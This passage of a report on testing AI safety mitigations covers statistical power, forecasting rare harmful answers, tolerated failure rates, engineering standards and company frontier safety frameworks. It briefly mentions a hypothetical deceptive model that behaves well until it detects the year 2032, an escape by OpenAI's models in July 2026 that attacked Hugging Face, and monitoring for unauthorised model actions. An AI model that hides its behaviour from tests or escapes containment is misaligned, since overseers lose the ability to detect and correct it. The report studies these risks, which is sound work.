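A test can avoid false passes by failing almost every mitigation, so a developer should also calculate the test's power before running it. Power is the probability that the test passes a mitigation that is good enough.

Suppose that a failure rate of 1% is unacceptable and a new mitigation has a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better. The table shows how often different pass criteria would accept a mitigation with the 1% rate and reject the good one:

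| Trials | Failures allowed | Inadequate mitigation passes | Good mitigation fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 299 | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0 | almost never | 95% |

With the number of trials fixed at 299, the developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Allowing one failure cuts the share of good mitigations rejected from 26% to 4%, but it quadruples the chance of a false pass. Running more trials can avoid this tradeoff. A test that allows two failures in 628 trials has the same 5% chance of a false pass as the first test but rejects only 3% of good mitigations.

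Failing the strict test in the last row is only weak evidence against a mitigation, because even one that is ten times better than necessary fails it 95% of the time. A developer might then abandon a useful safeguard, or decide the test is unreasonable and rerun it until something passes, which brings back the false passes that the strict criterion was meant to prevent.

Comparing two versions takes even more trials than checking one against a fixed limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a mitigation has halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, evaluators need about 3,679 requests in each arm, according to Kaur. With AdvBench's 520 requests per arm, the chance is 23%, so a developer would usually find "no significant difference" despite the real improvement. It could just as easily miss a decline, which matters more when it is comparing a new model with the last one. In *Adding Error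 Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives formulas for planning such comparisons and argues that evaluators should use the statistical methods of other sciences because evaluations are experiments.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Three million clean trials is already a lot for one kind of harm, and a developer may have dozens of kinds to test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, presents a method intended to get more information from a smaller test. The method estimates the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, which the paper calls the request's elicitation probability. A test that records only pass or fail can't distinguish a request with an elicitation probability of one in a million from a request with a probability of one in 1,000 if neither has produced a harmful answer.

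The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, predicts that the tail will be approximately straight under fairly general conditions.
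4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the worst request among n, and convert its score back into a probability.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. That means −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third each time the number of requests rises tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst request is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no failures, but a million requests would probably include one that works about once in every 15 tries.

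Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual results in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The misuse forecasts were that close 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

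The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they can lead to a false pass. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, although the largest relative errors tend to involve tiny probabilities.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because this takes little compute, but a model can give the same recipe in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. The extrapolations never exceeded a factor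 of 1,000, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

Angell and colleagues removed the need for a fixed sentence. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, so that harmful answers became common enough to sample. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimated probability for the original is 0.02%. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

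It also showed that a small change of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 rewordings that only replaced words with synonyms, the worst raised this chance to 28%. A test that includes only one version of each question can therefore miss almost all of the risk, however many answers the evaluators sample. Angell and colleagues tested only small models on single questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.

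Other researchers have tried to make the forecasts more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that forecasts from a small set of tasks more closely match the model's worst results on a larger set. This could make testing easier, but making failures predictable does not prevent them, and the developer has to check separately that the training has not made the worst cases worse.

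### The trials have to resemble real use

All the formulas in this section, and the forecasts, assume that the trials are a random sample from the conditions in which people will use the product. Suppose a mitigation handles 30,000 English requests without a failure but fails on every Welsh one. The zero-failure rule gives a correct bound for English but no information about Welsh. Kaur compared AdvBench and another common test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The difference is partly deliberate, because the test sets are supposed to contain attacks, but it means that a failure rate on them does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

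OpenAI's replays of past conversations come closer to meeting the assumption. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such replays predicted rates of misbehaviour after release better than tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. But even realistic tests need many trials. If some behaviour had never appeared in the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed for GPT-6 Astra, its true rate could still be about 1 in 18,000.

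Conditions can also change after the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate in tests before then could be practically zero, but the developer could not use that rate to predict how the model would behave in 2032. Hilton thinks examining the model's internal workings is more promising than sampling more of its answers.

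An adaptive attacker violates the assumption by searching for requests that work. For such attackers, Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, however many requests it contains, because the testers choose each request based on earlier answers. By this count, Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 amount to far fewer than 6,500 trials.

A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence if the testers are good enough. Suppose a type of red team breaks 90% of inadequate safeguards. An inadequate safeguard then survives one campaign 10% of the time and two independent campaigns 1% of the time. The developer has to measure this rate by having such teams attack safeguards it knows are inadequate. Kaur finds that almost no developer reports this rate, and without it, nobody can tell how much evidence an unsuccessful campaign provides.

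## How the pass criterion should depend on the risk

The zero-failure rule gives the number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate, but the developer has to choose that rate. Letting through 1 in 100 bad requests may be acceptable for a safeguard against insults but far too lenient for one against biological weapons. The developer can calculate a suitable rate from how much harm it is willing to tolerate.

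### Calculating the tolerated failure rate

Suppose that N attempts a year would get harmful help from an unprotected model. (For a risk without an attacker, an attempt is simply an innocent question that the model could answer harmfully.) The mitigation fails on a share f of these attempts, each failure leads to harm with probability q, and the harm has size H. The expected harm is then N × f × q × H a year. If T is the harm tolerated per year, the highest acceptable failure rate is:

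f = T / (N × q × H)

Two invented cases show how the formula works. Both measure harm in hospital admissions, so that the numbers are comparable.

In the first case, a million people a year ask a chatbot questions about medicine doses where a careless answer could cause an overdose. One careless answer in 100 puts the user in hospital, and they recover. In the second case, 1,000 people a year ask for help contaminating a water supply. One failure in 1,000 leads to a successful attack, which puts 10,000 people in hospital.

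| | Dose advice | Water supply | Water supply, with less harm tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a failure leads to harm (q) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Admissions per incident (H) | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tolerated admissions per year (T) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Tolerated failure rate (f) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Expected incidents | 100 a year | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

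With the same T, both cases allow the mitigation to fail 1% of the time. An attack on the water supply does 10,000 times as much harm as an overdose, but there are 1,000 times fewer attempts and each failure is ten times less likely to cause harm, so these differences cancel out. The criterion for the attack becomes stricter only when society tolerates less harm from it, as in the last column.

Severity does matter when everything else stays the same. If an attack put 100,000 people in hospital, the tolerated failure rate would fall by a factor of ten. If it put only 50 people in hospital, the formula would give f = 2. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the expected harm would be tolerable even without a mitigation.

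For risks from deliberate attackers, f has to be the share of attackers who eventually succeed rather than the share of requests that get through, because attackers can retry. A rate of 0.0001 would require 29,956 red-teaming campaigns in which no attack succeeds, which is more than any developer can run. Developers therefore have to translate the rate into the effort an attacker needs, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

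The developer also has to divide T among the risks it covers. If a model could assist ten kinds of attack and society tolerates 100 admissions a year from all of them together, T can average only ten for each kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to their sum. The same problem arises between companies, because five developers that each allow 100 admissions a year expose society to 500.

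### Whether grave harms deserve extra weight

Reducing T from 100 to 1 for the water supply is the same as counting each admission caused by an attack as 100 ordinary admissions. There are three common reasons for giving grave harms extra weight.

Some of them are irreversible. Doctors can treat an overdose, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen that has started to spread.

They can also harm many people at once. Ten thousand patients in one week would overwhelm a city's hospitals, and some people who would normally have recovered would die. This is a good reason to use a larger H, but a developer that also lowers T for the same reason counts those deaths twice.

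The third reason is that there may be no chance to learn from the first failure. Other high-risk industries improved their safety practices gradually by studying accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that irreversible or global harms from AI could remove this opportunity.

Suppose the mitigations in both invented cases fail 5% of the time instead of the tolerated 1%. Bad dose advice then causes 500 admissions a year instead of 100, and the developer has a good chance of noticing within months. Attacks on the water supply happen once in 20 years instead of once in 100. The chance of five years without an attack is 78% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one, so the developer would learn very little from such a period.

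The main objection is that extra weight can lead to more harm overall. Koessler and colleagues point out that using the same units and the same limit for different risks lets a company allocate its safety resources consistently. In either invented case, cutting the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 prevents 99 expected admissions a year. Suppose this costs $50 million for the water supply and $5 million for dose advice, and a developer has only $50 million. If it spends the money on the water supply, it prevents no more admissions than it could have prevented for $5 million, and an overdose is just as harmful to the person who takes it when nobody else is in hospital for the same reason.

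The size of the weight is also hard to justify, because a weight of ten would be as easy to defend as 100. Unequal limits do have precedents, however. Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill different numbers of people, and US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

The argument about learning holds up best against these objections because it depends on the developer's inability to correct a bad estimate in time, not on valuing one patient more than another. It implies that the extra weight should shrink if the developer finds a way to detect failures before they cause a disaster.

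### Other features that should change the test

Severity is only one of the features that determine how strict a test should be. Five others affect either the terms of the formula or the kind of evidence needed:

| Feature | When the test should be stricter | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the harm. A company can replace a stolen password but can't recall a published recipe for a toxin. | T falls. |
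| Speed of spread | The harm, or a jailbreak that enables it, spreads faster than the developer can respond. | N or H rises, and the mitigation has to work from the first day. |
| Skill needed | Beginners can use the model's help. | N rises. If only specialists can use the help, N is smaller, but the testers have to be specialists too. |
| Detectability after release | Failures leave no trace that the developer would see. | The developer needs more confidence and wider coverage before release. |
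| Availability elsewhere | No other tool offers the same help. | q rises, because it should count only the chance of harm that the model adds. |

These features can favour different levels of strictness for the same risk. For example, in *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) expect AI to cause relatively minor cybersecurity harms before major ones, because weak systems are easier to break into than well-defended ones. Organisations already report many cyber incidents, so developers and governments can learn from the early cases. This makes failures easier to detect than in biology, but attacks can also happen much faster, leaving less time to respond. A single severity grade would not show either difference.

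Availability elsewhere is the easiest feature to misuse. A developer can reasonably relax a safeguard if a search engine gives the same answer. But if every developer relaxes its safeguards because its competitors' models are equally helpful, safeguards disappear across the industry even though no single release adds much risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way. To avoid this, developers can compare their models with what people could do without any advanced AI.

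### What a developer can tighten

Lowering the allowed failure rate is only one way to make a test stricter. The next table shows how eight ways of tightening a test could apply to the two invented cases. The entries are illustrations, not established standards.

| What can be tightened | Dose advice | Water supply |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Confidence | 95% | 99% |
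| Attacker effort | Rephrased questions, but no deliberate attacks | Months of work by specialists, with other AI models to help |
| Coverage | Common medicines and main languages | All known routes of attack, rare languages and requests split across accounts |
| Tester independence | The developer's own staff | Outsiders who choose the tasks and judge the results |
| Safety margin | None, because refusing to give a correct dose can also cause harm | Block requests that are probably harmless if an error could be disastrous |
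| Who signs off | The head of the product's safety team | The board or a regulator |
| Timing | Before public release | Before public release, and before internal use if the model could act without a user's request |

The first two rows are the easiest to express in numbers, but tightening them isn't always the most useful change. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of clean trials needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000 only from 29,956 to about 46,050. But tightening either row doesn't help if the test leaves out the route an attacker would use. For a grave risk, it may be better to add new kinds of attack and more independent testers than to run another 16,000 trials of the same kind.

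A safety margin allows for errors in the estimates as well as in the test. If q could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.005, the developer can use 0.005. Caputo and colleagues recommend matching the margin to the measurement error, so risks that are easier to measure need smaller margins. For more severe risks, they also recommend larger margins and stronger evidence before anyone reduces those margins.

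Requiring approval from someone more senior makes it harder for a product team to accept a risk under pressure to release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The company could also be required to run more thorough evaluations with outside testers.

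The timing of tests should depend mainly on where the harm starts. Employees are unlikely to poison a water supply, so a developer can usually let them use a model before it has finished testing the safeguards against such attacks. But barriers against escapes like that of OpenAI's models in July 2026 need testing before internal use.

### How other industries match proof to consequences

Engineers faced the same question long before AI developers did. The standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as a controller that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs):

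| Level | Factor by which the system reduces the risk | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
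| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the safety system with the risk they can tolerate. IEC (2022), the international body that publishes the standard, gives the example of a machine that would kill one person about every ten years. A safety system that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, which is SIL 1 performance, lengthens the interval to about 800 years. The comparison is the same calculation as the formula for f. The invented mitigation that may fail 1 time in 100 is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the one that may fail 1 time in 10,000 is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

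The scale stops at SIL 4. For continuously operating systems, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, does not accept claims of fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours, however good the design.

The levels cover systematic failures as well as failure rates. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software rather than worn-out parts, and IEC says the levels were introduced because these failures are important. It cites a British study that traced 44% of 34 incidents involving control systems to the specification. In about 65% of the incidents, the fault was there before the system went into service. The standard therefore sets requirements for each phase of a system's life, from the first concept to later modifications, and for the competence of the people involved.

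Aviation has a similar scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these limits for failures of an airliner's systems:

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
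| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The differences between the limits for each class of failure imply how much extra weight aviation gives to large accidents. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, the two limits allow the same expected number of deaths per flight hour, so the larger accident gets no extra weight. If the catastrophic failure kills 20, its limit allows a tenth as many expected deaths as the hazardous limit, so each death in the larger accident counts ten times as much.

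The limit of one in a billion applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. British regulators derived it in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They roughly estimated that there was one severe accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft could have at most 100 types of catastrophic system failure, a number chosen for convenience, and allowed each type a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

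Even if the limit is met, a single fault must not cause a catastrophic failure, with very few exceptions. The FAA adds that a calculated probability below one in a billion does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Why testing cannot show such low rates

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can show by testing that software meets limits as strict as aviation's. They considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, one copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a statistically convincing test would take even longer.

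They then examined two shortcuts. One is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If this trend continued, the program would meet a limit of one in a billion after 23 bugs were removed. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

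The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote on each answer. Suppose each version fails once in a million inputs and the program handles one input a second. The probability that two versions fail together is about one in 100 million per hour if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about 1% if they aren't. To show that simultaneous failures are rare enough, engineers would have to run the long test of the combined system that they had hoped to avoid. In an earlier experiment with 27 versions of a program, simultaneous failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Developers who test AI safeguards one layer at a time face the same problem.

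Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding limits or give up demonstrating reliability by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

Some engineers go further and reject failure rates for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that software doesn't wear out, and that if it fails under certain conditions, it will fail whenever they recur. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, but the aviation software standard DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate.

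Aviation regulators ask for evidence about design and process instead. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so manufacturers can then use "development assurance", a set of checks that the requirements are correct and complete, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one part can't make the rest fail. The more severe the effects of a failure could be, the more rigorous these checks have to be.

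This approach has a good record. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. Tudor's company sells software for checking requirements and designs, so he has an interest in promoting such methods. We also can't tell from the record how much of the safety came from the standard, and the record excludes accidents caused by flawed requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

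### What transfers to AI

Several of these practices apply to AI mitigations. Before the test, a developer can set the tolerated failure rate based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, as engineers do when they choose a SIL. It can require that no single failure, such as a jailbreak or a misconfigured network, leads to a catastrophe. It should also check that the requirement itself is right, since a safeguard that blocks the wrong requests would still pass a test based on the wrong requirement.

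The time barrier that Butler and Finelli describe matters less for some AI tests. They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, showing the reliability in their example takes 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. Many safeguards against rare requests fit this description. If 1,000 copies of a model each take ten seconds to answer, they can complete 300,000 trials in 50 minutes. IEC 61508 suggests that number of trials, all without a failure, for SIL 4 with 95% confidence.

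For AI, the harder problem is making the trials informative, because the 300,000 requests have to resemble real ones and someone has to judge the answers. AI safeguards also face attackers who look for the weakest part of the design and share what they find online. A newly discovered jailbreak can raise a safeguard's failure rate overnight, whereas failure rates for aircraft parts stay fairly stable until the parts wear out.

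Aviation's alternative is also weaker for AI. Engineers write down what flight software must do and can check the code against those requirements. A language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can inspect its weights to check that it will refuse every harmful request. Developers can still use conventional methods for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that sends requests to a classifier, enforces account bans or keeps a test environment off the internet. Careful checks of this software could have prevented Anthropic's evaluation incidents, in which models had internet access by mistake.

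The FAA has a useful precedent for cases where nobody can estimate a probability. It exempts emergency lighting from the usual probability limits, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of errors by pilots and mechanics. AI developers could treat attackers' behaviour the same way, by requiring specific protections even when they can't estimate how much each one reduces the risk.

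### The costs of being strict

Stricter tests take time and money, but the greatest harm is to users when a safeguard blocks their legitimate work. A researcher may be unable to get help with a vaccine, or a company may have to wait to repair a security flaw. SecureBio found such a tradeoff in its test of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier.

A developer can estimate when a stricter safeguard does more harm than good. Suppose tightening the safeguard in the water supply case prevents 99 expected hospital admissions a year but blocks another 50,000 legitimate requests. That is about 505 blocked requests for each admission prevented. If answering those requests would have prevented more than one admission per 505 requests, for example by helping a doctor recognise a poisoning, the stricter safeguard does more harm than good. If the blocked users can get the same help from another tool within minutes,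 blocking them does much less harm.

Developers rarely know what users would have achieved if their requests had not been blocked. Caputo and colleagues agree that lost benefits should count, but find them even harder to measure than risks, so they recommend concentrating on harms until better comparisons are possible. This is cautious, but it consistently favours strictness because only the harms are quantified. Developers could at least record how many legitimate requests they block and ask some of the affected users what happened next.

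Other industries handle the tradeoff by setting two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues describe, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, many industries require companies to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics consider this rule vague and think it encourages excessive caution. But it prevents companies from accepting a risk just below the upper limit when they could reduce it cheaply.

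### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

Most of the numbers behind a tolerated failure rate such as 0.0001 are guesses, so the rate is less exact than it looks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Little historical data exists on rare and severe harms from AI. Other harms, such as discrimination, are hard to measure on any common scale.

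The formula makes the problem worse because errors in its terms multiply. Suppose that in the water supply case the estimates of N, q and H could each be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all three are wrong in the same direction, f could be from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000, which would require from about 1,100 to 810,000 clean trials. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, but the result could still easily be wrong by a factor of seven.

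One reply, from Stelling and colleagues, is that a developer without an explicit limit still sets one implicitly when it decides which mitigations are sufficient. Outsiders then find it harder to challenge the limit or to notice when the developer relaxes it. This is a good argument for publishing T, which is a decision about how much harm to accept, but it is a weaker defence of f because f also depends on estimates of N, q and H that may be wrong.

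Rough numbers can still be useful if developers show the range. If every plausible estimate requires a failure rate below 1 in 370, a developer knows that 100 trials are too few, even if it can't choose between 1,100 and 810,000. Like the uplift model described earlier, the calculation also helps people identify which estimate they disagree about.

When evaluators can't estimate even a rough range for a risk, Caputo and colleagues recommend choosing representative scenarios and describing which developments would put a system in each risk category. A mitigation test could then require the safeguards to hold in every scenario in a given category. Evaluators wouldn't have to invent probabilities to use this criterion, but it depends on their having thought of the right scenarios.

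Companies may also underestimate the risk on purpose. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit gives them an incentive to do so, and that the uncertainty makes it easy. If a company halves its estimates of both N and q, it can accept a failure rate four times as high without changing its stated limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outsiders make some of the estimates and asking different people about different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no one person can choose the final result. They also advise companies to use risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates become more reliable. Regulators that impose a limit may have to produce their own estimates to check whether companies meet it.

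## What company rules and laws require, and who decides

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how strict their mitigation tests should be. The main safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe in detail how capable a model has to be before it needs strong protection, but none sets a numerical standard for that protection. Laws in the European Union and California require such policies but let developers set the numbers.

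METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published frontier AI safety policy. Most of these policies consist of promises that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company will put certain protections in place before taking the next step.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two sets of rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are voluntary policies on the most severe risks. Google DeepMind's equivalent is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their other sets of rules mainly to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

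| Framework | How the company ranks risks | Evidence about mitigations | Measurable pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | High or Critical capability in three fields | High: a report on the safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development too | OpenAI promises a threshold for each safeguard but states no values |
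| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | A written justification that the residual risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | None for mitigations |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Four capability thresholds | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained | No number, but one comparison with older classifiers |
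| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control | A description of the company's approach to mitigations | None in Anthropic's announcement |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) | Tracked and critical capability levels | An assessment of residual risk at both levels, plus a safety case at the critical level | None |

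### High and Critical capability at OpenAI

OpenAI rates each model separately in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one could create a new kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can help a novice make a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents.

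High models generally need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and Critical models also need them during development. If a model is High in cybersecurity, it needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. Models that are High in self-improvement need only security controls, such as protection against theft of their weights.

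OpenAI also has two definitions of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Frontier Governance Framework starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe only under the Frontier Governance Framework.

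OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, it picks safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and an "efficacy threshold". The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.

OpenAI gives examples of what it might measure, including how many resources red-teamers need to succeed, how quickly staff can fix a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open undetected. Each could have a numerical threshold, but OpenAI gives no values and warns that the examples are not a checklist.

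The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the practice of rerunning capability evaluations with the safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls "flawed". A model that refuses every question in a biology exam gets a low score, but that score gives little information about what a persistent attacker could get from the model.

The Frontier Governance Framework adds a safety margin. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The margin makes strong protection necessary sooner, but it doesn't determine how well the protection has to work. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification for a release, which could help it decide when to repeat a test.

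### How GPT-6 Astra became the first Critical model

When OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, none of its models had reached the Critical level, and the company had not specified which safeguards would be enough at that level. It promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before a model became Critical.

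On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, the first model to reach that point. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient, and it released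 the model two days later.

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September decision used the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needed while preparing to release one.

OpenAI did state two requirements for Astra. The safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. They also had to quickly detect and contain dangerous unauthorised actions by the model. But OpenAI gave no acceptable failure rate for either requirement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the jailbreak tests, and OpenAI did not say how low that rate would have had to be to delay the release.

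OpenAI's new rules for monitoring its own research are more specific. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. An outside assessor could check the response times against the company's logs. However, the time limits apply only to activity that the monitors flag, and OpenAI sets no target for the share of misbehaviour they must detect.

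The August pause shows that a developer may accept what OpenAI calls "great cost and delays" under rules it wrote itself. It is weaker evidence that such rules work without an incident to prompt action, because OpenAI's models had already attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to extend the revised Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. The staged safety reviews in its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, are a step toward that.

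### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not implement adequate protections before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

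The current thresholds concern models that can:

- help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- help a well-resourced team make new ones
- sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate research in fields such as AI.

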